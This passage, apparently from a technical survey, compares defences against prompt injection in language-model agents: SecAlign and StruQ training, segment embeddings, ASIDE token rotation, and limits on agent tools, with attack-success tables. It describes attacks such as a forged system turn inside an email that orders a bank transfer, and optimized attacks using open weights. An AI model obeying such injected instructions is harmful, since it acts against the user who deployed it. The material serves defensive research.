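| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 24.6 |
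| Falcon3 7B | 94.2 | 48.8 | 81.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7 | 46.2 | 64.9 | 73.6 |

SecAlign is nearly perfect on the two Llama models but fails most of the time on Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, where even StruQ, whose training objective is weaker in theory, does better. The comparison covers only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all three defences come from overlapping teams led by Sizhe Chen. Still, the results give developers a good reason to repeat the attack on their own model rather than rely on a result from Llama.

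### Marking the source of every token

Delimiters mark where untrusted data starts and ends, but a word inside the data has the same input vector as it would in an instruction. The model has to infer from context whether the word is part of the data or an instruction. Another approach encodes that information in every token's vector.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) by adding a learned vector for the token's role:

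$$x_i = E[t_i] + S[r_i]$$

$E[t_i]$ is the token's usual input vector and $S[r_i]$ is the vector for role $r_i$, such as system, user or data. BERT used the same technique to distinguish two sentences.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. It takes the numbers in each data token's vector in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what it means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples with no simulated attacks.

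The rotation would also apply to a forged marker in a tool result, even if the tokenizer gave it a reserved id, and to an ordinary token whose normal vector resembles the marker's. In principle, this removes the weakness that the adaptive attacker found in the source-aware encoder, though the published results don't include that attack.

To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction in either part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 points compared with a model that used special tokens as delimiters and a prompt explaining them. Answer quality stayed about the same, except that Mistral 7B scored lower on one of two measures.

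The improvement against injections was smaller. These are average attack success rates across the models:

| Test | Special tokens and a prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, familiar type | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, unfamiliar type | 45% | 36% |

The role vectors added by Wu and colleagues brought gains of at most 2 points in the same tests. Zverev and colleagues also found that, in the later layers, role vectors separated instructions from data less well than rotation did. ASIDE's failure rates remain high, but its training included no attacks, so developers could combine it with training like SecAlign's. The figures come from standard injections, not from attacks optimized against a model with rotated vectors.

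### Limiting what an agent can do

No model-level defence stops every attack, so an operator can also limit the damage from a successful one. *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this by preventing untrusted data from controlling which actions an agent takes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize this month's invoices. Before the agent opens any email, the software can limit it to reading mail and writing a summary, with the bank transfer tool disabled. If an email then contains a forged system turn that orders a payment, the model may try to obey, but it can't make the transfer. This defence works regardless of the forged turn's token ids or vectors.

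The email could still make the summary false. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, the transfer tool would have to be available, and a hostile email could supply the wrong account number. Preventing that would take a separate rule in the software, such as paying only accounts the user has approved.

Chen and colleagues say in the DefensiveTokens paper that this type of defence stops only injections that try to change an agent's sequence of actions, and noticeably reduces usefulness. An agent that has to fix its plan in advance can't easily respond to what it learns along the way. But the restriction doesn't depend on predicting how a model will react to unfamiliar text, so it is the better safeguard for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

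All the defences in the table below assume an attacker who has only text access to the running system. The optimized attacks also need a copy of the weights, which anyone can download for an open model.

| Defence | Access the defender needs | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting markers | Incoming text | Blocks legitimate text; misses strings that aren't on the list |
| Deleting markers | Incoming text | Changes documents; misses strings that aren't on the list |
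| Splitting option | Tokenizer settings | Often leaves tool-protocol tokens intact |
| Source-aware encoder | Tokenizer, and a record of where each passage came from | Ordinary tokens with similar vectors; plain injected instructions |
| StruQ | Weights, delimiters and filter | Optimized attacks; unsuitable for open-ended chat |
| SecAlign | Weights, delimiters and filter | Optimized attacks on some models; large loss of agent capability |
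| Meta-SecAlign | Weights, and a library that keeps untrusted text in its own message | A few standard attacks; forged turns if the library lets them through |
| DefensiveTokens | Weights for training, then only the model's input | Optimized attacks, which succeed about half the time on average |
| Segment embeddings | Weights, input layer and each token's source | Most standard attacks that already worked |
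| ASIDE | Weights, input layer and each token's source | 5% to 36% of standard attacks |
| Limits on actions | The software that runs the tools | False answers; misuse of permitted tools; less flexible agents |
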